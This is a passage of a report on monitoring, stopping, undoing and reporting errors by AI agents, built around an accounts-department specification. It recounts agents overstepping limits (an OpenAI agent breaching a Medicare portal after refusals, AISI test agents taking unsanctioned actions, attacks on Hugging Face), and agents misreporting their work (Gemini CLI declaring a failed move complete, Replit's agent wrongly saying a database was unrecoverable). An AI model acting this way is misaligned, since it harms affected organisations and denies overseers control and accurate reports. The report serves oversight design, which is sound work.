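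For a single department, storage is probably the smallest of these problems, since half a year's screenshots fit on one hard disk. Detection is also becoming cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a system at Anthropic that checks model outputs for policy violations. It originally added 23% to computing costs, but the company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on every output and a more expensive check only on the outputs the first one flagged.

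The time people spend on review is harder to reduce. Spending 233 seconds on each of 1,000 tasks a day would take 65 hours, or eight full-time reviewers. Reviewing only CURA's alerts at a 2% failure rate would take less than five hours a day, but this would rise to 47 hours at 10,000 tasks a day. An organisation whose agents take on more work therefore has to lower the false-alarm rate, hire reviewers or leave alerts unanswered.

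Srikumar and Nguyen's proposal to match monitoring to risk treats each agent as a whole. A computer-using agent needs finer distinctions, because it may look up a supplier's address and change that supplier's bank details within the same minute. If 50 of the 1,000 daily tasks involve bank details or payments, one person could review all 50 in a little over three hours. This is practical now and doesn't depend on an alarm that misses more than half of failures.

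Narrower monitoring leaves more errors undiscovered among the other 950 tasks. Srikumar and Nguyen cite network security, where companies learned to log perhaps one packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate can reveal a pattern in heavy traffic, but it would almost certainly miss a single wrong bill. Programs that compare the ledger with invoices and purchase orders cost little to run, so they should check every task even if people review only a few.

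Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies need to monitor agents as well as restrict what they can do, because restrictions work only for failures that somebody has predicted, and monitoring exists for the rest. The Harlow Packaging bill supports their argument, since the agent broke none of the department's rules about its authority. But somebody also has to think of an error before writing an alert rule for it, so even a narrow scheme needs a random sample.

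## Stopping the agent, undoing its work and telling those affected

A clerk who opens an alert and finds a real error needs to stop the agent at once. Typing a stop command is unreliable, as the Meta director found when she told OpenClaw to stop deleting her email. The model has to interpret the command like any other text, and may misread or overlook it. A reliable stop acts on something outside the model, such as the harness, the session, the account or the machine.

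### Four ways to stop

| Method | How soon it works | An action already sent | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the loop | Before the next action, if the harness checks that often | Runs to completion | An open form, unsaved entries and a signed-in account |
| End the session | Within seconds | The program's server may still complete it | A partly finished task without its unsaved entries, and perhaps background jobs |
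| Withdraw credentials | At once for new sign-ins, later for open sessions | Runs to completion | Entries that only another account can correct |
| Isolate the machine | Within seconds or minutes | Runs to completion if it has left the machine | Local programs that may still be running |

Pausing the loop usually does the least damage. The harness stops carrying out actions and discards any reply that arrives from the model, while the program stays open. The clerk can then look at the form, correct it and let the agent continue. How quickly the agent stops depends on how often the harness checks for a pause. If it checks only when the model replies, a script of 200 record edits, running at one every five seconds, could continue for almost 17 minutes after the clerk presses the button. The harness therefore has to check before each action in a batch and be able to interrupt a running script.

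If the harness doesn't respond, someone can end the session by closing the agent's browser or signing the agent out. This discards unsaved entries, and closing a desktop program usually erases its undo history. A long export that the agent started may keep running as a separate process after its window closes.

An administrator can stop every task under the agent's account by withdrawing its credentials, even without knowing which computer it is using. But many programs check a password only at sign-in and then rely on a temporary token. If the accounting program renews its tokens once an hour, an agent that enters an invoice every three minutes could add up to 20 more after the administrator disables its account. The administrator should also end the account's open sessions, and the department should test in advance how long the agent can keep working.

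Isolating the machine by cutting its network connection suits an agent whose behaviour nobody yet understands, because it cuts the agent off from every outside program at once. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the harness loses contact with it and the loop stops. But a script already on the machine can still delete local files, and a shared folder may copy those deletions to everyone else when the connection returns. Somebody should inspect the waiting changes before reconnecting the machine.

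Stopping the agent does not cancel an action that another system has already accepted. If the agent has scheduled an email for 17:00 or put a bill in that night's payment run, the mail server will still send the email and the accounting program will still pay the bill. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine therefore recommends a tested procedure for cancelling queued actions as well as halting the agent and revoking its credentials.

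### What a stop leaves half finished

Suppose a manager asks the agent to replace a supplier's bank account, and the agent deletes the old account before adding the new one. Stopping the agent between these steps leaves the supplier with no account, so a payment due that night will fail. A harness can avoid this by offering two controls, one that stops the agent immediately and one that lets it finish or cancel the current entry first. The immediate stop is the better choice if the current entry may be the error.

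Sometimes nobody knows whether the last action succeeded. If the harness clicked "Save" and lost its connection before the next screenshot, the ledger may or may not contain the bill. An agent that resumes from the old screenshot may click again and create a duplicate. A person or a program has to check the ledger for the bill before the agent continues.

Restarting a long task can duplicate work the agent has already done. If the agent stopped after 37 of 60 invoices, the next run needs a list of those 37, taken from the ledger rather than the agent's own account of its progress. A rule that rejects a second bill with the same supplier and invoice number would catch some duplicates if the list is wrong.

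Stopping an agent is simplest before it has changed anything, because there is nothing to undo. In the OSWorld runs that Kumar and colleagues monitored, the agent's software first used tools that could read files and inspect windows without altering them. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks before changing anything, and it refused none of the possible ones.

### Halting the task or handing it over

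An automatic stop also ends some tasks that are going well. Kumar and colleagues found that halting each run when CURA, their run-time alarm, went off cut the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. At this setting, the alarm wrongly stopped about 29 of the 290 runs that would have succeeded (one in ten) and caught about 35 failing runs (49% of failures), so the stops were right only slightly more often than wrong. Halting saved 27% of the agent's steps.

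Handing flagged tasks to a supervisor, the stronger model Claude Opus 5, avoided the loss. The researchers used a more sensitive setting for this scheme, and it flagged 46 of the successful runs. When they reran those 46 tasks with the supervisor available, 38 succeeded again and eight failed. The scheme also recovered 23 failures, so the total rose from 290 solved tasks to 305, or 84.5%. Some tasks in both groups may have changed result only because the agent tried them again.

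These figures don't account for the harm done by half-finished work, because every OSWorld task starts on a freshly prepared computer. In an accounts department, 29 needless stops could leave the clerk with 29 partly entered bills to sort out. With an alarm as imprecise as CURA, it is better to pause the agent, show the clerk the screen and let her continue, correct or end the task. If she takes an hour to answer, the department loses little except time, as long as the harness takes a new screenshot before it clicks again.

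### Saving evidence before anyone resets the machine

Many organisations run each task on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that their software deletes when the task ends. Ending the session can therefore destroy the downloaded files, the open form and any screenshots stored there. Pausing the agent or isolating the machine leaves time to copy the disk and, where the software allows it, the memory. The department should make that copy before restoring a backup, because restoring replaces the damaged files and removes the evidence of what happened.

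Withdrawing credentials can also remove evidence. An identity system may show only an account's current permissions, so once the administrator removes them, an investigator may be unable to tell what the agent was allowed to do when it acted. Infosecurity Magazine recommends having evidence of the permissions that applied at the time of the action. If the agent is already paused, the administrator can export its permissions before removing them, but stopping an agent that is still doing harm matters more than preserving this evidence.

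The article also suggests a rehearsal. Staff choose one consequential action that an agent took last week and try to answer five questions from existing records alone: which agent acted, what permissions it had at the time, why the action was allowed, what the agent had read beforehand, and in what order everything happened. For the Harlow Packaging bill, showing what the agent had read would require a copy of the invoice and the screenshot of the supplier list. If either is missing, the department finds out before it has a real incident to investigate.

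Stored records can reveal incidents that triggered no alarm. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told a parliamentary hearing the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

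### Ways to undo an action

The program's undo command is the quickest remedy when available. It usually reverses the latest action first, so if the agent made ten good edits after its mistake, the clerk has to undo those too. Many business programs can't undo an entry after the user clicks "Save", so the clerk must cancel or delete it instead.

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring last night's snapshot of the ledger at 15:00 would remove the agent's error and everything the rest of the department entered that day. Taking a snapshot before each task reduces this loss, but it has to cover the system that the agent changed. If the department restores only the agent's virtual machine, the desktop returns to its state on Monday morning, but the Harlow Packaging bill remains in the ledger on another server. The restored agent has no record of entering the bill and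 may enter it again.

A correcting entry cancels a mistake but leaves it in the history. For the Harlow bill, the clerk could record a credit of £1,240.00 against Harlow Packaging and a new bill for the same amount from Harlow Paper. Vanlightly describes a similar practice in databases that only add records, where a later event retracts an earlier one. A correcting entry is usually best for a ledger because it preserves colleagues' later work and shows an auditor what happened. But it doesn't correct copies, so a manager who exported the supplier balances on Tuesday has the wrong figures until somebody sends new ones.

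Undoing effects outside the organisation depends on other people's cooperation. The company can ask a supplier to delete a payroll file, but it can't check that every copy has gone. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies AI models, describes cleaning up after one of its cybersecurity tests in its *Incident Report* (2026). It needed help from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to remove material its test agents had left there. Later agents in the same test had already reused an earlier agent's accounts and files, so ending one run wouldn't have removed everything that could cause trouble in the next.

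### Who should make the repair

An agent that made a mistake is often a poor choice to repair it. In July 2025, a user was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands rather than a graphical interface. He asked it to rename a folder and move his files into a new subfolder. Vanlightly recounts that the command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a folder that didn't exist, which deleted them.

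The agent listed the contents of the original folder, found it empty and declared that part of the task complete. A successful move would also have left the folder empty, so the check couldn't distinguish success from the loss of every file. Looking in the new folder would have revealed the problem. When the user asked the agent to reverse the move, it tried to recover files from a folder that had never existed.

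Replit's coding agent made the opposite error when it told a founder that he couldn't restore his database, although he could. In both cases, the agent misjudged what could be recovered because its account of the system was false. Vanlightly argues for recovery controls that don't depend on the agent, including backups that it can't alter. A person should use the program's own records to choose the repair. If there are hundreds of entries to correct, a tested script can then carry it out.

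### The Medicare portal incident by stage

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The published accounts don't establish whether it used a graphical interface.

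Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament show how long each stage of the response took. The times below, reported by Information Age, are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Interval | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internal record | 19 June, about 4–5 am | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to email | By 12 August | 10 September, 2:42 am | At least 29 days |
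| Email to inbox check | 10 September, 2:42 am | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| Inbox check to national cyber authority | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 15 September, 5:26 pm | 4 days 3 hours 14 minutes |
| Cyber authority to portal offline | 15 September, 5:26 pm | 15 September, 6 pm | 34 minutes |

Other accounts, including Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, date the access to 18 June. It was still 18 June in San Francisco at that hour, so the two dates probably refer to the same event. Counting from 18 June makes the first delay 55 days.

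The whole sequence took about 88 and a half days, and 83 of those passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. The agent's run had presumably ended long before then, since OpenAI found no evidence of continuing access. But other attackers could have exploited the same weakness until the portal went offline.

A run-time alarm would have shortened the first delay most. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, and the portal had also refused some of its requests. A rule that flagged a refusal followed by access through another route could have alerted somebody that day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet contact. According to KBC, this allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to a later breach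 within 48 hours.

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A 72-hour notification deadline, counted from the internal record, would have required OpenAI to send its email by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon later accepted that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

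The email then waited in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked this inbox daily, but the message still waited more than 24 hours. A phone call to a named security officer would have removed most of this delay, as would an automatic reminder to OpenAI that nobody had acknowledged its message.

About half of the next four days fell on a weekend. Staff began validating the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday with help from penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by trying to break in. They rated the incident low-impact, told the national cyber authority (the Australian Signals Directorate), and took the portal offline 34 minutes later. Services Australia could have closed the portal first and validated the weakness afterwards. The portal's users were mainly researchers, so closing it for a weekend would probably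 have caused little harm.

The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon, a member of the minister's staff had asked by text whether the agency had involved the institute, and the answer was no. A list of people to inform, written before any incident, would have made the question unnecessary.

### Shorter incidents in 2026

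AISI responded faster during its test. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

The agents had been acting outside the limits of their test since 25 July, so detection may have taken up to about three days, and response no more than an hour. Infosecurity Magazine cites that hour as evidence that the monitoring was quick enough, but the hour doesn't include the time before detection. Halving the response time would have saved at most 30 minutes. AISI concluded that it needed monitoring designed to track an evaluation as it runs, because its general security system had detected the traffic only afterwards.

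AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs. The agents targeted real people and organisations, but AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In the most serious case, a person outside AISI recognised malicious code and refused to accept it. The outcome depended partly on that person and partly on how quickly AISI responded.

In March 2026, an employee at Meta followed an AI agent's flawed advice, which exposed data to unauthorised engineers for about two hours. Because this is the full length of the exposure, the comparable AISI figure is the three days of activity rather than the hour AISI took to respond.

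OpenAI's technical report dates its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to 11–13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected its agents with it four days later, on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". According to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the intrusion apparently occurred several days before OpenAI knew of it.

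An organisation may also learn of its agent's error from someone it harmed, for example if Harlow Paper phones about an unpaid invoice. The organisation needs a contact point that outsiders can find, staffed by someone who can connect a complaint with the agent's task. If that person promises to chase the payment but doesn't link the complaint to the agent, the agent may keep making the same mistake.

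None of the published accounts of these incidents describes an agent controlling a computer through its screen. AISI and OpenAI were testing cybersecurity skills, and at Meta a person changed the access settings. The delays are better evidence about how organisations respond than about how quickly they would notice an agent's mistaken click.

### Disclosure is not detection

Manifold Security, an AI security company, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator didn't intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

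That figure doesn't measure detection latency. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach by day 54 and notified the agency on day 83, and the Australian public learned of it about two weeks later. AISI detected its incident within about three days and published its account on 4 August, ten days after the activity began. How quickly a company discloses an incident doesn't show how good its monitoring is, because it may disclose long after detection or on the same day.

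The ledger also omits incidents that nobody reported. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Without the Reuters report, the incident might have remained secret. Small errors that a company corrects within an hour are probably missing too. The typical delay across all incidents could therefore be longer or shorter than 70 days.

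Few disclosures contain enough detail to help other organisations prevent the same error. Only 24% of the incidents in the ledger came with a full root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. A company that uses the same vendor's agent often can't tell whether the problem affects its own tasks.

Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was too long, but that the right delay depends partly on how long a company needs to fix its weaknesses. That is a good reason to delay a public announcement that could help attackers, but not to delay telling the organisation whose system has the weakness, because it can't begin the repair until it knows.

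### Duties to stop and to report

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that regularly left records half changed might not meet that requirement. Under Article 26, deployers must suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk of the kinds the Act covers. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

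These duties share the postponed dates of the logging rules, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type of system. Article 73 adds deadlines for providers to report serious incidents to the national authority:

- 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, in most cases
- Ten days if somebody has died
- Two days for a widespread infringement, or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

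A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Article 73 of the Act applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before the same two dates.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers only death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Harlow Packaging bill does not meet that definition.

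The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more likely to matter to an accounts department. It has applied since 25 May 2018 and covers personal data breaches regardless of what software caused them. An organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to its data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The organisation needn't report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights or freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must generally inform the people affected as well.

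A breach can be an accidental loss or alteration of personal data as well as a disclosure, so an agent may trigger the rule by deleting the only copy of the staff records or by emailing the payroll to a supplier. Suppose the agent sends that email on Monday and the clerk discovers it on Thursday at 15:00. The 72 hours end on Sunday at 15:00, so the company should have somebody who can file a report at the weekend. The deadline doesn't limit how long detection takes, because the three days before the discovery don't count towards it.

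On 10 November 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that the government would propose legislation in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. His government accepted a weaker recommendation, which was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, since they currently decide for themselves whether to do so.

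### What to tell the people affected

Many of an accounts agent's errors will fall outside these laws, so the department has to decide whom to tell and when. OpenAI's email to Services Australia covered most of what a recipient needs. It described what the model had done, which files it had reached and what the review had not found, and it offered evidence. Its main faults were that it arrived late and went to the wrong people. Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, so they contacted technical counterparts.

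An early notice may contain mistakes. Australia's deputy prime minister first described the agent's contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal". Documents released later show that the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of them. A notice should therefore separate what the organisation has confirmed from what it is still investigating, and give a time for the next update.

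If the company has already paid Harlow Packaging, the clerk should tell that supplier the amount and date of the mistaken payment and how to return it. The clerk should also tell Harlow Paper when its payment will arrive. If the agent sent someone's bank details to the wrong supplier, the clerk should tell that person first, because they may need to warn their bank. The clerk can make these calls while the investigation continues.

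## A worked specification to settle before deployment

An accounts department can write down most of its monitoring decisions in a few pages before the agent touches a real bill. This example covers one agent with its own account in a desktop accounting program. The agent enters supplier invoices and updates supplier details from 9:00 to 17:00, handling one invoice every three minutes, or 160 a day. A draft bill has no effect until somebody posts it, and the program pays posted bills at 18:00. All the times and limits are invented, and another department would have to work out its own.

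| Class of action | Worst harm | Undo window | Latency budget | Check used | Alert recipient | Means of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Private data leaves the company | None once it has left | One working day, with email and web access blocked | Account limited to suppliers and bills; daily list of unusual records opened | Accounts manager | Pause the harness |
| Draft a bill | Wasted work | Until somebody posts the draft | One working day | A program compares the draft with the invoice | Accounts clerk | Pause the harness |
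| Edit a record, such as posting a bill or changing an address | The same mistake on every bill | Until the payment run | One hour | A program compares the form with the invoice before "Save" and reads the ledger afterwards | Accounts clerk, then the manager | Automatic stop or the clerk's pause button; hold the payment run |
| Change bank details, a phone number or an email address | A supplier's money goes to a stranger | Until the next payment run | None; somebody must check first | The agent fills in a request; the clerk phones the supplier and makes the change | Accounts manager, if the agent tries to make the change | The account lacks permission |
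| Release a payment | A whole day's payments go astray | None the company controls | None | Two people release each run | Accounts manager, at once | The account lacks permission; end its sessions after any attempt |

### An hour for a bill, and none for a bank account

The one-hour budget for posting bills is based on the loss the department will accept. In an hour the agent can post 20 wrong bills, and a clerk who spends five minutes on each needs another 100 minutes to correct them. The clerk can finish before the payment run only if the error began at least 160 minutes earlier, by 15:20. The department rounds this to 15:00 and sets the program to pay bills posted after that time the following evening, so some suppliers get their money a day late, which does little harm.

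The hour is split as in the earlier example, with 40 minutes for recognising the error and 20 for stopping the agent. At 15:30 a program also compares all the day's payable bills with their purchase orders. This check is too late for the one-hour budget, but the money is still in the company's account, and holding the payment run gives the clerk time to correct the bills.

A wrong bank account in a supplier's record is easy to correct until the next payment run, so the undo window alone would allow several hours to catch the error. But nothing inside the company is likely to reveal it in that time. Suppose a letter asks the department to pay Harlow Paper into a new account, and the agent copies the number correctly. A program comparing the record with the letter will find no difference, even if a fraudster wrote the letter. Harlow Paper knows the right number but may not complain until a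 payment is overdue.

The change would also undermine the rule that compares each bill's account number with the supplier's record. With the record wrong, the rule would accept bills with the same wrong number and reject bills with the right one.

The clerk therefore phones the supplier, using the number already on file, and enters the change herself. Contact details are in the same row as bank details because an agent that could edit phone numbers might already have replaced the number on file with the one in the fraudster's letter. At ten minutes each, calls about two changes a week take 20 minutes, whereas calls about 160 bills a day would take nearly 27 hours daily.

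In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit log looks legitimate because a trusted account performed every action. The log would look just as legitimate if an uncompromised agent followed instructions in a forged letter.

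IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, includes an account from Dayos, a company that builds agents for business software and already sorts its agent's work in a similar way. Dayos scored each type of IT request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. An engineer approves the agent's proposed fix in another 30%, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos is describing its own product and gives no error rates, but its review criterion is worth adding to stakes and reversibility, because a person could realistically review two bank changes a week but not 160 bills a day.

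### Testing with planted errors

The department still has to test the plan in the table, which it can do in a copy of the accounting program with two days' worth of past invoices. Of the 320 invoices, 30 lead to a planted error. The other 290 let the test measure false alarms and keep the clerk from assuming that every invoice is wrong.

The errors should include a wrong supplier, a wrong amount, a duplicate, a statement entered as an invoice, a change to an unrelated record and an entry in the wrong company's books. Some should involve long account numbers or addresses. IMDA describes tests by Google and three Singapore government agencies in which an agent that relied on screenshots had difficulty reproducing longer text accurately.

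A planted error has to leave the same evidence as a real one. If the tester changes a click after the harness has recorded the model's request, the log will show a mismatch between the requested and executed clicks, which a real misreading would not produce. So the tester should change the model's reply before the harness records it. In some cases the tester should change the stated purpose too, because a real misreading can affect both the click and its stated purpose.

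The clock starts when the agent takes a wrong action and stops when a person or program identifies that action as wrong. An alert that nobody has read does not stop the clock. The department should treat an error recognised after more than 40 minutes as missed, since that delay would have exceeded the budget in real work.

Suppose the checks catch all 30 errors in time. This doesn't show that they will catch every error. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching *n* errors in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

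(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *m*) is about −*m* when *m* is small. For 30 errors it gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. Catching all 30 could therefore still mean missing almost one error in ten in general. One miss in 30 raises the bound to about 15%. To lower the bound to 1%, the department would have to plant about 300 errors and catch them all.

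The bound applies to the mixture of errors in the test as a whole. If the 30 errors consist of six kinds with five examples each, and duplicates are one kind, catching all five duplicates still leaves a possible miss rate of up to 45% for duplicates. Repeating an identical error doesn't help much, because a fixed rule that catches it once will catch it every time. The examples need to differ in ways that could affect the check, such as a poor scan or two suppliers with similar names.

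Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because the people who choose them tend to pick the mistakes they had in mind when they wrote the rules. Staff may be more alert during a test than in the third month of correct bills. Real errors are more likely on confusing invoices, where the program that checks the agent may misread the same figure as the agent. DeAction, the pre-execution check described earlier, caught a smaller share of unprompted agent errors than of prompted ones. Someone outside the team should choose the planted errors, preferably from corrections that clerks made to their own work before the agent was introduced.

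### Attempting what the agent may not do

The department also has to test the permissions it withheld. A tester signs in as the agent and tries three ways to change a bank account, using the supplier form, a file import and a keyboard shortcut. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes testing blocks with several routes to the same forbidden result. A block passes only if it prevents any outside effect and leaves a complete record of the attempt. The department relies on that record to alert the manager.

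### The unannounced stop drill

If staff know when a stop drill will happen, they will be at their desks, and the drill will measure little more than how fast the button works. An unannounced drill also measures how long someone takes to see the alert and decide what to do.

The accounts manager and an internal auditor agree on a week for the test, and the auditor chooses the exact time. While the agent is working in the copy of the program, the auditor triggers an alert that requires a person to respond. The auditor records when somebody opens the alert, when they recognise the problem and when the agent makes its last change. The time of the last change has to come from the accounting program's history, because the harness may report a pause while a script is still running.

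The drill passes if recognition takes no more than 40 minutes, the agent stops within another 20, and the clerk can correctly list any half-finished entries. One drill should take place while the clerk is at lunch, to test whether the alert reaches the deputy. In another, nobody should answer the alert, and the harness should pause the agent by itself, because IMDA recommends refusing an agent's actions by default when its human supervisors are unreachable.

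Three successful drills would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, by the same arithmetic as before. Drills are mainly useful for finding faults, such as a deputy who has no permission to pause the agent.

### Reconstructing a task from the logs

For the last test, someone from outside the team gets a task number and access to the logs, but can't open the ledger or ask the team questions. They write down what the clerk asked for, what the agent saw, what it changed, who or what allowed each change, and what the agent left unfinished. The department then compares this account with the ledger's history. The test passes if the account includes every change that happened and no others. An hour is a reasonable limit for one invoice.

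The task should include a planted side effect, such as a changed address for another supplier. Otherwise, a reader who knows what an invoice normally involves might fill gaps in the log by guessing. A second test should use an older task whose screenshots are almost due for deletion.

The cyber agencies warn that agents' logs can be large, repetitive and loosely structured, so a complete log may still be hard to use. AWS suggests saving searches in advance for common questions. If the outsider needs an engineer to find all the screenshots for task AP-2317, the department should save that search and run the test again.

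A log can also show why an agent went wrong. In one of the Singapore tests, agents helped people apply for social assistance and often included personal details that the application didn't need. The recorded reasoning showed that the agent sometimes considered those details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include everything it was given. Each explanation suggests a different correction to the instructions, although the stated reasoning may not be the actual cause.

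### Starting and widening use

Once the tests pass, the agent should spend two weeks only drafting bills. The clerk checks and posts each one and records every correction. This produces about 1,600 drafts. If 2% contain an error, the department will have about 32 real errors to test its checks on, and it can compare the share caught with the share of planted errors caught.

The clerk's corrections are reliable only if she reads the drafts. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because few rejections and short review times may mean that they approve without reading. A low rejection rate could also mean that the agent's drafts are good. Planting a few wrong drafts would help distinguish the two.

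The department can then let the agent post bills of up to £500, and later up to £2,000. It should widen one permission at a time, so that it can trace a rise in errors to the change. Singapore's government technology agency introduced coding agents in a similar way. It began with its own staff and lower-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. During that first phase, it built central logging for the next.

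The department could reasonably move to £2,000 once reviewers have examined 300 randomly chosen bills and found no error that the checks missed. The 95% upper bound on the share of bills with such an error would then be about 1%, assuming that the reviewers recognise errors. Reviewing 5% of 160 bills a day, they would need 38 working days. If that is too slow, the department can review more bills a day, but reducing the total to 30 would raise the bound to 10%.

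### Suspending use and testing again

The specification should also list events that return the agent to drafting or stop it altogether:

- A payment goes to the wrong account because of the agent.
- The agent's account succeeds in doing something the table forbids.
- Logging or alerting fails for more than 15 minutes.
- Nobody answers an urgent alert by its deadline.
- The checks miss a planted error in the monthly test.

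The clerk should be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone. Only the manager should restart it, and only after somebody has found the cause. Staff also need to be able to do the work without the agent. IMDA warns that people may lose the skill to do a process by hand, which could make a department reluctant to suspend an agent even when it should. The clerk can keep in practice by entering one morning's invoices by hand each week.

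The department should run new tests whenever the model, instructions, harness or accounting program changes. It can give the old and new versions the same 100 invoices in the copy of the program and compare the bills. Assaraf recommends a similar comparison across model versions, so that a change in the model isn't mistaken for a change in the business. Somebody should explain each difference, even if it turns out not to be a mistake. The department should then repeat the planted-error tests and recalibrate any alarm that depends on the agent's normal behaviour.

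Even a small change to the agent's instructions should require the planted-error test, because one added sentence telling the agent to choose the first supplier in the list could misdirect dozens of bills a day. IMDA proposes a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to the agent's instructions, than for a new model, but that would be too lenient here. A new version of the accounting program may need the permission tests as well, because it could add another way to edit a bank account.

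Some changes happen without a new version. AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* warns that a baseline of normal behaviour set once at deployment will cause false alarms as legitimate work changes. But if a program keeps updating the baseline, gradual deterioration can come to count as normal. Repeating the same planted errors every month avoids this, because their correct answers stay the same.

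### How published guidance compares

On 1 May 2026, the American cyber agency CISA announced the international guidance it had co-written (CISA). IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework later that month. Neither document sets a maximum time for detecting an error.

NIST, the American standards agency, hasn't finished its guidance for agents. It is preparing control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of security controls adapted from a general baseline. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still lists the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposed. The draft outline available there covers predictive AI.

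| Guidance | Logs | Monitoring | Stopping | Limit on detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Searchable records of decisions and actions that nobody can alter, with personal data protected | Current baselines of behaviour, performance measures and dashboards | Repair instructions on dashboards | None |
| IMDA | Complete records that nobody can delete, with priority for database changes and payments | Alert thresholds, anomaly detection and checks on human reviewers | Halt the agent for serious alerts and refuse actions when approvers are unreachable | None |
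| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Agents can't write to logs, and a person approves any deletion | Independent monitors compare agents' reports with system logs | Interrupt tasks, restrict permissions automatically and reverse changes | None |
| NIST | Agent overlays still proposed | Agent overlays still proposed | Agent overlays still proposed | None |

AWS comes closest to giving a number when it asks for dashboards that show an agent's health and any bottlenecks "within seconds". It also wants to shorten the average time to detection. But a dashboard could show within a second that the agent had posted a bill without showing that it had entered the wrong supplier.

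A single limit would not suit every agent, because an hour may be suitable for posting bills but far too long for deleting a database. The guidance could ask each organisation to set a limit for each class of action and test whether it meets that limit. Without one, a department could follow all the advice on logs and alerts and still take three days to notice the Harlow Packaging bill.

The cyber agencies are also stricter than this specification about which tasks agents should do. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Drafting bills probably qualifies if the agent can't see private data, but posting them is debatable, and changing bank details or releasing payments clearly doesn't qualify. The agencies also want people, rather than the agent, to decide in advance which actions need approval, and the table sets these out.

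### What a small organisation can leave out

Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent. A company with ten invoices a day would probably waste money building everything in this specification. If the agent only drafts bills and the owner spends a minute comparing each with its invoice, checking takes ten minutes a day. At 160 invoices a day, it would take two hours and 40 minutes, and letting the agent post some bills by itself would be more attractive.

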